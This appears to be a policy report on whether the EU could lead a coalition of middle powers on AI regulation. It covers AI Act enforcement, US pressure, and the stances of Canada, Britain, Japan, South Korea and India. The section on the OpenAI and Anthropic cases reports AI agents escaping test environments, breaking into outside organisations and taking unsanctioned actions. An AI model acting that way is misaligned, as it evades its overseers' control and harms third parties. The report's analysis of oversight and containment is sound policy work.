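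But withdrawal would hurt European users too. If the Commission took the best cyber-defence model off the market, a hospital in Lyon would lose it, just as it lost Fable 5 in June. The threat of withdrawal is most credible when Europeans have a good alternative, so a large frontier premium weakens the EU as a regulator as well as a customer. Brookings writes that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management." That seems too harsh for safety testing, where regulation can reduce exposure even if Europe builds nothing, but it fairly describes the EU's position when it considers a ban.

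### The Brussels effect and its five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread abroad when companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. For example, when the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main privacy rights to customers around the world.

Bradford argues that this happens only under five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator capable and the rules strict. The rules must also have "inelastic targets", meaning the people or businesses they cover cannot easily move elsewhere. Finally, the product must be "non-divisible", meaning a separate version for Europe is impossible or too expensive to make.

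The EU easily meets the first condition, but its regulatory capacity is more doubtful. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission wants to add 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. It can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI argues that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. A team of this size could probably supervise five or six companies seriously if it could also hire people who understand their newest systems.

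The EU's AI rules are strict compared with those of middle powers, which are generally lax. The AI Act lets developers test their own models, and California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A company that applies the same precautions in Tokyo and Berlin may therefore be following California's law or its own earlier promises rather than the Act.

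The AI Act partly meets the fourth condition. A developer cannot escape the rules by moving its headquarters to Singapore, because they apply to anyone who sells in the EU, but it can avoid them by not selling there. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the US and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU only that July. In 2024 Apple held back several AI features from the EU, and Meta withheld a model that could process images. These companies were mostly worried about EU privacy and competition law, but the AI Act could also lead companies to delay or withhold products.

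Google and Apple brought the products to Europe within a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that his company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but said within days that it had no plans to leave. A permanent exit therefore seems unlikely. A delay of four months is much more likely, and could leave Europeans using the previous generation of models.

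### Whether developers can make a separate version for Europe

Non-divisibility is the most disputed condition. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing arguments. Christoph (2026) argues that AI differs from data protection. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing data, and then had little reason to keep less protective ones for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give its European customers extra risk assessments and disclosures, which cost little to write compared with building the model.

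Iradukunda (2025) argues that companies that sign the Code will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model rather than the products built on it, and making a different model for each market would cost too much.

Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. If reducing a risk means changing the model, EU rules could affect users everywhere, but only if the EU specifies them early enough, because a developer that has already finished training will look for a cheaper fix than changing the model.

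Both arguments are partly right, because the Act and the Code cover several kinds of measures. The table shows how easily a developer could limit each kind to Europe. These are inferences from how the measures work, not findings about what companies do.

| Safety measure | Could a developer limit it to Europe? | Likely benefit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining two models | Large |
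| Protecting the weights from theft | Hardly, since a thief needs only one copy | Large |
| Testing before release | It could hide the results elsewhere, but would still know them | Moderate |
| Filtering users' requests | Yes, by their location | Small, unless the developer uses the filter everywhere |
| Sending reports to the AI Office | Yes | Small, unless someone shares them |

Iradukunda's argument is stronger for the measures that matter most in preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a developer finds that its model can help a novice make a nerve agent, and retrains the model to satisfy the Commission. The developer could still offer the old version in Brazil, but doing so would save little money and create an unreasonable risk. Christoph's argument holds for paperwork, and probably also for filters that annoy paying customers.

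The Brussels effect can therefore give people in Canada or Japan a safer model without giving their governments any more influence over it. The EU's AI Office would receive the safety report and could demand changes. The Canadian government could do neither, and would have no say if the EU later relaxed the rules.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Other governments would have more influence if they adopted similar rules, but few have done so. Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of the study's twenty jurisdictions for GPAI provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a completed search had found nothing, so readers can tell a real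 gap from an area nobody had checked. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

The study identified 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 of these (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none. Most governments address similar subjects, but through advice, plans and unpassed bills.

The gap between activity and legal force is clearest in evaluation. Of the 136 evaluation provisions the study counts, only six are binding and 90 include self-assessment. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Britain's AISI may know more than the AI Office about testing models, but it cannot order a developer to change one.

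The EU appears to be nearly alone in imposing a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The study's main finding is that no other jurisdiction does so, but its detailed section counts an article of South Korea's AI law as a binding duty on the company that built the model. Among the governments in the sample, only the EU combines such a duty with a specialised body that can enforce it.

The EU has few competitors in making rules for frontier models, but not many governments have followed its lead. They have mostly borrowed the AI Act's category of "high-risk" systems, which covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU has adopted the Act's general-purpose AI (GPAI) category by name. Chile's government proposed a text closely modelled on the Act, but academics, companies and civil society all opposed it at public hearings.

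A coalition that wanted to align its members' rules would also first have to agree on basic definitions. Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions that define GPAI or something similar do so by describing the models or naming the kind of content they produce. Numerical thresholds are easier to negotiate than descriptions, but they also differ between jurisdictions. South Korea uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and adds two further conditions. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest duties but outside the class South Korea defines.

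The EU text is most useful as a starting point for addressing the risk that AI systems escape human control. Eleven of the study's provisions on assessing systemic risk mention loss of control. Five of those call for an assessment early enough to affect the model before release, and all five come from EU instruments. A coalition worried about this risk has hardly any other legal text to work from.

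Other countries may have better ways to work with the EU than copying the Act. Schwab and colleagues also report Iradukunda's proposal that other countries record serious incidents using the Code's harm categories and share the records with the AI Office. For example, if Kenya's authorities found that a model was helping fraudsters impersonate banks, they could send their evidence to the office, which could demand an explanation and a fix. If the developer then changed the model itself, Kenyans would benefit too.

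This would be much quicker than passing twenty similar laws, but the partnership would be unequal, because the better-resourced side would tend to set the agenda and the methods. The AI Office also has to keep developers' trade secrets confidential, so it could receive evidence from a partner such as Kenya more easily than it could share what it had learned from a developer such as OpenAI. A coalition would need agreements on sharing sensitive findings, and the EU would have to do more for its partners than receive their complaints.

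The study probably makes the EU look slightly better than it is, because its categories are based partly on the AI Act. It also measures what documents require rather than what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so a country with no binding provisions may still have considerable control.

### Delays and divided governments

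The EU has meanwhile postponed the part of the Act that other countries have copied most. The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, according to the European Commission. It did not postpone enforcement of the GPAI rules. It also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and these bans took effect on 2 December 2026. But a government considering a similar law may reasonably wait to see whether the EU can apply its own.

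Member states have disagreed about regulating models from the beginning. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany were partly protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha. All the governments accepted a compromise in February 2024, but the argument continued. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in applying the Act, and a month later executives from dozens of European companies, including ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay.

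These divisions affect new laws more than enforcement. The Commission alone enforces the GPAI rules, so France would have no veto over a fine for Mistral or OpenAI. National authorities enforce the rules for many AI products, and some may lack the staff to do it well. Governments can still privately press the Commission, refuse the AI Office more money or amend the Act.

Leading a coalition would require more agreement among member states than enforcing the Act. The Commission can open an investigation by itself, but it cannot promise Canada that EU governments will restrict exports or share a supercomputer. France's resistance to Pax Silica showed how long even a non-binding foreign commitment can take. Brookings adds that member states still compete over where to put data centres, whose national champion should lead and who should pay. A partner might therefore doubt that Brussels could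 deliver a joint policy, even if it trusted Brussels to regulate OpenAI.

### American pressure and the limits of the law

The US government regards many EU digital rules as attacks on American companies. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price," according to Soares. An AI fine of €600 million would probably provoke a similar reaction.

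The possible retaliation is large compared with the fine. The EU exported roughly €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If volumes stayed the same, one extra percentage point of tariffs would cost about €5 billion a year, almost nine times the fine, although American buyers would pay part of it. Brookings also expects that Washington might respond to a middle-power AI coalition with licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts or pressure through security relationships.

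Washington may object to the coalition itself as well as to the fines. Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity. According to Brookings, the letter says that a commitment to Pax Silica is incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover an EU-led group. It is not publicly known whether officials sent the letter, but even a draft gives Japan or South Korea reason to consider how the United States might respond if they joined a European initiative.

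The EU can make retaliation harder to justify, but it cannot remove this pressure by writing better rules. The Commission would be in a stronger position if it applied the same tests to Mistral and Chinese developers, published as much of its reasoning as confidentiality allowed, and began with a clear failure that American safety experts also criticised.

The AI Act exempts AI systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, which include some of the most dangerous uses of AI. If an American company built a hacking system only for intelligence agencies, the Act would not let the Commission inspect it, even if the agencies used it against European networks. European governments wanted this exemption to protect their own security services. EU leadership through the Act would therefore cover commercial AI and leave military AI to separate negotiations.

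### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The first serious test of the Commission's new powers concerns a second exemption, for research. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its system had escaped and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Containing AI agents is difficult for governments too. Schwab and colleagues note that, in ten of its own evaluation runs, AISI recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

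The Commission was slow to react in public. In July, an association of small European technology companies complained that Europe's response had been "silence". According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October, Commissioner Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Also on 9 October, the Commission convened its Scientific Panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

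Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says these could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations. As of 6 December, it said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

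Both incidents happened during tests, so the Act may not cover them. According to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that this puts the incidents out of the Commission's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

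The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act also applies before release. According to the text in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, developers must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its sale or use. They must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing a model with systemic risk. These duties would make little sense if the law applied only from the day of release. An exemption for research before sale would also not cover further tests of a model already on sale.

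The Act also says that the research exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could hardly apply this provision to an accidental escape, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. The argument about risks from development seems stronger, though a court could still read the exemption broadly.

If the Commission won, the Act would cover careless testing in a Californian laboratory, one of the main sources of exposure. If it lost, developers could run dangerous tests on unreleased models with little fear of the Act until EU legislators changed it. The companies might also avoid a ruling by promising better containment, which the Commission could accept and take into account when setting any fine. That would be a less impressive victory and would leave the law unclear for the next case.

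The Commission also does not rely on the AI Act alone. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 it opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over sexual images connected with the chatbot Grok. But that law would not help much with an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory.

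Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. By early December, four months in, the regulator had not publicly announced a formal investigation under the GPAI rules. That is not unusually slow for a new regulator with a difficult legal question, and rushing a case that then failed in court would do more damage than waiting until January to begin a careful one. For potential partners, the practical result will matter more than the size of a fine. Better containment at OpenAI would protect hospitals in Toronto as well as Toulouse, but a €600 million fine would help protect them only if it changed how the company ran its tests.

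## Whether the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India would follow the EU

Other governments can benefit from EU enforcement without following the EU's lead. Following the EU would mean adopting compatible rules, taking common positions and sometimes turning down a separate offer from Washington. Whether a government would do this depends on how much it relies on the United States for security, what agreements it has already signed with Washington, how much its AI law differs from the EU's, how close its ties with Brussels are, and what it would gain or lose by joining a bloc.

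### Canada and the Alliance for the Future

Canada is politically the closest of the five to the EU, but it is very exposed to American retaliation. It shares an air-defence command, NORAD, with the United States and sent about three-quarters of its goods exports there in 2024. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax within two days. However, Canada has less of a special relationship with the United States on AI to protect, because the United States signed "technology prosperity deals" with Britain, Japan and South Korea in the autumn of 2025 but not with Canada.

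Canadian law would not be much of an obstacle. A bill to regulate "high-impact" AI systems lapsed in January 2025, leaving a voluntary 2023 code for generative AI in place. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* that officials were considering an AI regulatory body. A country still designing its rules can make them compatible with the EU's more easily than one that must amend an existing law.

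Canada and the EU had been moving closer on AI for a year. In December 2025 they signed one memorandum on AI and another on digital credentials, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025). The AI memorandum covers standards, regulation, skills and access to computing power. Portugal Global's *European Union and Canada strengthen their digital partnership* adds that the two sides will explore building advanced models for public purposes, such as monitoring extreme weather, and discuss how to share the data that large models need.

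Canada and the European Union launched the Alliance for the Future at a summit in Montreal on 30 October 2026. Their joint statement (Canada and the European Union, 2026) describes the aim as "a common prosperity and economic security space". AI is only a small part of the alliance, which covers subjects from energy to Arctic security. They plan to work together on the infrastructure behind AI, including "trusted and sovereign cloud" services, computing power, data, models and software. They also want to bring their standards closer together through CETA, their existing trade agreement.

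Some of the plans are more specific:

- Canada has joined EuroHPC, which runs 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories". Researchers and companies will have to apply for time on them.
- Canada is building a public AI supercomputer of its own for C$890 million. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told McLauchlan that it could become part of the European network.
- The two sides concluded a Digital Trade Agreement, which protects flows of data against rules that would force companies to store it locally.
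- They will take the first steps towards a direct transatlantic data cable. About 80% of Canada's internet traffic currently passes through the United States.

These measures would help Canadian researchers and might make it harder for American agencies to monitor Canadian traffic. They would do little during a cut-off. At Leicht's prices, C$890 million would buy about 7,000 chips and the data centres to hold them, and Canada would share the European machines with many other users.

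The most ambitious part of the plan is to make Canada an "associate member" of the EU, a status that does not exist in EU law. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed this in September, but governments led by Germany found the idea too vague and vetoed the term, according to Echikson (2026) in *Canada's "Associate" EU Membership Should Be Digital*. The day before the summit opened, Smith (2026) reported in *Digital trade and critical minerals emerge as key pieces* that defining the status was "taking a back seat" to more immediate goals.

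The joint statement by Canada and the EU refers to an "ever-closer association" short of full membership. The two sides will define this association by their next summit in June 2027. The statement does not use the disputed term "associate member", as Smith (2026) points out in *Canada and EU announce 'ever-closer association' to bolster economic security*, but Carney and von der Leyen did. Carney, the Prime Minister of Canada, announced that Canada was on its way to becoming an associate member, but added that the "substance, scale, and scope" of the membership were still to be determined.

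That leaves open most of what matters for an AI coalition. Norway adopts most of the EU's single-market law without a vote on it, while Switzerland negotiates its access sector by sector. The AI Act might apply in Canada if it accepted terms like Norway's, but under terms like Switzerland's the two sides could leave AI out. Canada and the EU also have not settled whether Canada would pay into the EU budget, or whether either would help if Washington cut off the other's access to AI models.

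European industrial policy could also discourage these countries from following the EU. Echikson warns that a proposed EU law on cloud services and AI might exclude non-European companies from public contracts, and that Canadian, Japanese and South Korean firms might be ineligible for the highest level of a cybersecurity certificate. Canada is planning "Buy-in-Canada" rules of its own. A coalition whose members shut each other's companies out of public contracts would lose much of the demand that Brookings hopes joint procurement could create.

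Fortune's *Canada expects to seal a deal in June* (2026) reports that Trump has already suggested the association might be a "hostile act" and warned that Europe would face tariffs if he saw it that way. He was responding to an association with hardly any content, so a joint policy on American AI companies would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

Canada seems the most likely of the five to follow the EU, because it would gain markets and computing power it cannot provide for itself. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he could not think of a more aligned partner outside the EU, The Logic reported. But Canada does not see itself as a follower, and its government describes the alliance as a partnership with a "variable geometry" of other nations. *Carney, top EU official push Canada associate membership* (Arab News, 2026) reports that like-minded countries would be welcome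 to join. Canada might accept EU rules more readily if it appeared to be one of the alliance's founders.

### The United Kingdom

Britain is geographically closer to the EU and sends about 40% of its exports there, but it would find it harder to follow. It works with American intelligence through the Five Eyes, and its nuclear submarines carry missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy. It also left the EU in 2020 partly to make its own laws. A British government that adopted EU AI rules that it had no vote on would face the objection that it was giving up that power, which no other candidate would face.

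British governments long expected that closeness to Washington would bring access to technology. The Technology Prosperity Deal, signed during Trump's state visit in September 2025, seemed to confirm this and came with promises of £150 billion in investment. By July 2026 the deal was reportedly "on ice", according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). Britain had kept its tax on digital services and banned social media for under-16s, despite a warning from the US Embassy that the rules would burden American companies. So Britain resists American pressure on particular laws, and it has held out longer than Canada on digital taxes.

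The British government was already looking for other partners before the June directive. On 28 April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. According to *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ARY News, AISI's tests of Claude Mythos had attracted interest from many countries. Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at a meeting of testing institutes in July. Kendall's examples included two EU members but not the EU itself. One remark is limited evidence, but Britain has often preferred to deal with individual European governments rather than the EU.

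Prime Minister Keir Starmer resigned on 22 June, ten days after the directive, and Andy Burnham replaced him that summer. Chatham House reported in July that reducing reliance on American technology was an emerging part of Burnham's thinking. It advised him to secure enough computing power at home to run critical services. Any surplus could go to British researchers and companies, and to a technology "stack" shared with other middle powers. It also recommended investing in European and Commonwealth open-source projects, but stressed that none of this would replace the relationship with the United States.

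Burnham has little to bargain with on infrastructure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that British industrial electricity costs three times as much as American, which makes Britain an expensive place to build the data centres it might offer to host in exchange for access to models. Carnegie also judged it unclear whether Britain would have access to the most important AI capabilities, and on what terms.

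Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help advance that cooperation. In November the British government signed both the Paris Call and the American-led San Francisco Declaration, which suggests that it wants to coordinate with other middle powers as long as it does not have to choose between them and the United States.

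Britain also differs greatly from the EU on AI law. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of July 2026 Schwab and colleagues had found no binding requirement in Britain that developers evaluate their models.

Britain and the EU could still help each other a lot by combining AISI's testing skill with the AI Office's power to order a fix. If they shared their findings, the EU would have better evidence and Britain would have more influence over the companies. But American companies might stop giving AISI early access to their models if its reports could lead to EU fines. So Britain would need an agreement on which findings it could share, and it would probably keep the most sensitive ones within the Five Eyes.

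### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and Europe could not take its place. About 55,000 American troops are stationed in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea, where they help to deter China and North Korea. If Washington made AI policy a test of loyalty, both governments would have to put keeping those troops ahead of the EU's views on model evaluation.

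Japan and South Korea also have more to lose from their agreements with the United States. In late October 2025, each signed a technology prosperity deal, a non-binding memorandum on cooperation in AI research, standards and exports. These deals accompanied much larger trade agreements, in which Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion in return for lower tariffs. In January 2026, Trump threatened to raise the tariff on South Korean goods from 15% back to 25% because the country's parliament had been slow to approve the trade agreement.

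South Korea also promised that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. It can still regulate AI, but Washington can now object that any duty falling mainly on OpenAI and Google breaks that promise. If South Korea adopted the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, Washington could easily describe them as discriminatory, even though they also apply to Mistral.

Japan and South Korea both signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch in December 2025, six months before the EU. Brookings reads this as evidence that joining a framework run from Washington "remains the default" until middle powers build their own, despite their growing suspicion of the United States. This seems right, although both countries also had good commercial reasons to join, since they sell chips, materials and equipment to the American side. Their entry shows that they turn first to Washington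 when both a supply chain and an alliance are at stake. It is weaker evidence of whom they would follow on model testing, where they already work with the European Commission.

Of the five, South Korea has the law most like the EU's. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content and places extra duties on "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country, so the government has someone to deal with when an American model causes harm.

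Enforcement is much milder than in Europe. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for OpenAI, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. The law is still useful for a coalition because it gives South Korea rules to build on. South Korea could accept a safety report written for the EU's AI Office as proof of compliance with those rules, and the EU could accept South Korean reports in return, without either side changing its threshold.

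Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with the government. Officials can investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but the Act contains no fines. The lack of fines matters less if Japanese companies treat guidance as an order, as the expert consulted by Schwab and colleagues said they do, but it is doubtful that a Californian company would do the same.

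Japan is therefore unlikely to adopt anything like the AI Act's penalties. It could work with Europe more naturally through the Hiroshima Process, which it began. A company that answered the OECD's questionnaire in enough detail, and let someone check the answers, could use the same document in Japan and the EU. The EU would have to start from a Japanese process, but Japan would probably cooperate more willingly than if the EU presented it with a finished text.

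Japan and South Korea have trade agreements with the EU and have had "digital partnerships" with it since 2022. South Korea also joined part of the EU's Horizon Europe research programme in 2025. Echikson calls the digital partnerships "non-binding talk shops". They could become more useful if the EU guaranteed that Japanese and South Korean companies would qualify for its public contracts and highest security ratings, but European suppliers would then get less protection than the EU wants to give them.

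A closer bloc would benefit Japan and South Korea mainly because a common policy would make Washington less likely to punish one of them alone. Their chip materials and memory are among the strongest assets that any middle power has, but using this leverage would put their security at risk. They would therefore probably not commit themselves unless the United States had already become a much less reliable ally.

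### India

India relies less on American protection than the other four. It has no defence treaty with the United States and hosts no American troops, and more than a third of the arms it imported between 2020 and 2024 came from Russia. Its governments stayed out of both Cold War blocs, a policy known as non-alignment, and now talk of "strategic autonomy", which in practice means working with several powers without allying with any of them. India belongs to the Quad, a security group with the United States, Japan and Australia, and to BRICS, whose members include China and Russia.

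American pressure has made the EU more attractive to India, but mainly as an additional partner. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, partly because India was buying Russian oil. India responded by working on its other relationships, and in January 2026 it concluded negotiations on a trade agreement with the EU. A few days later it reached an understanding with Washington that cut the tariff to 18%, and in February it joined Pax Silica.

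India's AI rules differ greatly from the EU's in both purpose and legal force. The government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now. They rely on existing laws, voluntary measures and seven broad principles, and propose new expert bodies to advise ministries. India does impose binding duties on online platforms, which have had to label AI-generated content since February 2026, but these duties apply to platforms that spread the content, whoever developed the model.

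This is close to what Leicht recommends for middle powers. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his view, foreign governments could once regulate technology companies from a distance because few people paid attention, but no longer can. He thinks governments should concentrate on how people and companies use AI. India has reached a similar position for its own reasons, because it considers access to AI a more urgent problem than most of the risks the AI Act covers.

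India's AI programme lets start-ups and researchers rent chips for well under a dollar an hour, and it supports models in Indian languages. A farmer who speaks Marathi may gain more from a mediocre model that works in Marathi than from a well-tested one that doesn't. India would therefore have little reason to join a coalition that mostly imposed safety duties, and would be more interested in one that offered shared computing power, open-weight models or guaranteed access on the same terms as Europeans.

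India is also wary of European standards. It has opposed the EU's carbon border levy for years, arguing that Brussels was imposing its climate policy on poorer exporters. India could object to an EU proposal to test AI models for the same reason if Indian companies had to pay for European tests. If the EU paid for tests in Hindi and Tamil and shared the methods, India would have a practical reason to take part.

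A bloc would gain a lot from Indian membership, including a market of 1.4 billion people and more credibility outside the rich world. India would gain less, because one of its main advantages is that it can deal with everyone. Of the five countries, India is the least likely to accept common positions on many issues, but it could be a good partner on a few.

### What each government would probably accept

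The likely answer thus depends on what the EU asks for. The table gives rough judgments about four possible requests.

| | Share test methods and incident reports | Adopt duties like the AI Act's | Pool computing power | Retaliate together after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada** | Very likely | Possible | Already does | Unlikely |
| **UK** | Very likely | Possible, under its own law | Likely for research | Very unlikely |
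| **Japan** | Very likely | Unlikely, except as guidance | Possible | Unlikely |
| **South Korea** | Very likely | Partly does | Possible | Unlikely |
| **India** | Possible | Unlikely | Likely, if it gains capacity | Very unlikely |

The pattern is discouraging for a bloc, because the five countries are most willing to cooperate where they risk little and least willing where cooperation would give them the most leverage over the United States. The answers in the last column would change if the United States imposed a long and general cut-off, because governments would then have less to lose.

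### An illustration of the coordination problem

Even a government that wants a bloc may stay out because it doubts that the others will join. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this works.

Suppose Japan has to choose between joining an EU-led bloc and making a separate deal with the United States. The American deal is worth 2. The bloc is worth 3 if it holds and 0 if it fails. If the chance that the bloc holds is *p*, joining is worth 3*p* on average. Japan should therefore join only if *p* is at least two-thirds.

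Suppose each of the other four countries has a 90% chance of joining, independently of the rest. If the bloc needs all four, its chance of success is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. That is just below two-thirds, so Japan stays out even though each of the others is very likely to join.

If any three of the four are enough, the bloc also survives when exactly one stays out. This can happen in four ways, each with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, and together they add 29.2 percentage points. The total chance of success is then 94.8%, so Japan joins.

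| Other members the bloc needs | Chance of success | Average value of joining | How likely each of the others must be to join before Japan does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 65.6% | 1.97 | 90.4% |
| Any three | 94.8% | 2.84 | 71% |
| Any two | 99.6% | 2.99 | 49% |

The last column is the most useful for designing a coalition. If the bloc can work with any two of the other countries, Japan can join even when it thinks each of them has only about an even chance of joining. Governments could therefore agree that their commitments take effect once a certain number have joined, as treaties often do, including the Council of Europe's AI convention.

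The example leaves out a lot, however. The smaller bloc might be worth less than 3, although if any three members were enough, it would still be worth joining at any value above about 2.1. The United States could also offer a better separate deal. If that deal were worth 2.9, Japan would take it even if any three members were enough.

The example also assumes that the EU always holds together. If the coalition also fails whenever EU governments disagree, then under the any-three rule Japan would join only if those governments were at least 70% likely to stay united. France's dispute with other members over Pax Silica would make a careful Japanese official hesitate to assume a probability that high.

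The decisions are also not independent. If the other four would all respond to the same events in the same way, they might join together 90% of the time, and even the strictest rule would then give a 90% chance of success. But a single American threat could also drive all four away at once. Each government's decision also depends on what it expects the others to do, so the 90% partly reflects confidence in the bloc. A shared expectation that the bloc will succeed or fail is therefore self-fulfilling.

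The payoff of 0 for failure is pessimistic, because Japan could probably still get some kind of American deal after a bloc collapsed. If that deal were worth 1, Japan would need only a 50% chance of success, and it would join even if success required all four other countries to join.

The example's most unrealistic assumption is that a country must choose between the EU and the United States. Britain and Japan signed both a European and an American initiative within a week in November, apparently without penalty. Washington could force a choice, and the draft State Department letter on "duplicative initiatives" suggests it has considered doing so. Until it does, the example applies mainly to a bloc that plans to retaliate. Governments can share test methods without giving up an American deal, which is one reason so many have agreed to do it.

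### Alternatives to EU leadership

Britain has a reasonable claim to lead on testing. It has the most experienced evaluators, coordinates the international testing network and has a better relationship with American developers than the Commission does. It will also hold the G20 presidency, which Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues it could use to lead on global guardrails, though only if the United States and China take part. But Britain has a much smaller market than the EU and no law requiring developers to act on AISI's findings. Other governments might also suspect that it would side with Washington in a serious dispute, because it depends on American intelligence and weapons.

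Canada is already assembling partners of its own. It began the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany and has since agreed to explore cooperation with Norway and Finland. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) mentions frontier models designed for safety from the start, but only as something to explore. Carney has the clearest plan for middle-power cooperation of any leader, and his country's partners do not fear Canada. Its main weakness is its dependence on trade with the United States. This makes it the country Washington can hurt most easily, so a coalition led by Canada would be fragile.

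Britain and Canada could also begin with an agreement between themselves. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, proposes one on using AI in industry and the armed forces, which allies in Asia and Europe could join later. Two governments can agree quickly, and these two already trust each other enough to share intelligence. They would have little leverage over American companies until others joined, so the agreement seems better suited to starting a coalition than to leading one.

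The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea could form a core group and take turns chairing it, as G7 members do, which might avoid the question of who is in charge. Japan would find such a group easier to join than one run from Brussels. The AI summits show the risk of rotation, since each host changed the focus and work on safety lost momentum after Seoul. The core group would need a small permanent staff and a fixed list of tasks, so that a new chair could add projects but not drop existing ones.

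Separate groups for separate issues are the most realistic alternative, and governments are already forming them. The former British foreign secretary William Hague (2026) supports such "plurilateral" networks as one of four ways for middle powers to protect themselves, along with reformed international institutions, new agreements on global threats and stronger national capabilities. On AI, the EU could lead on market rules and serious incidents, and Britain on testing. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could coordinate on chip equipment and materials, and India could help lead a group on access and languages.

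This arrangement would suit the five better than an EU-led bloc because each could contribute what it is good at, and Washington would have no single organisation to oppose. The EU would still have the most influence, because only its findings could lead to a large fine, but it would have to accept British test methods and Japanese reporting forms. That would be difficult for the Commission, which is used to others adopting its rules.

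The main drawback would appear in a crisis. If Washington cut off European access to AI models, the market-rules group would have reason to respond but would need the chip group's leverage, and nobody would be responsible for coordinating the two. Countries could prepare by agreeing in advance who would call an emergency meeting and what action each would consider. Chatham House (2026) considers global AI governance close to impossible under present conditions, but it similarly advises governments to prepare now for an AI-driven crisis, because coordination may become possible then.

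## Whether a coalition could restrain AI development in the US and China

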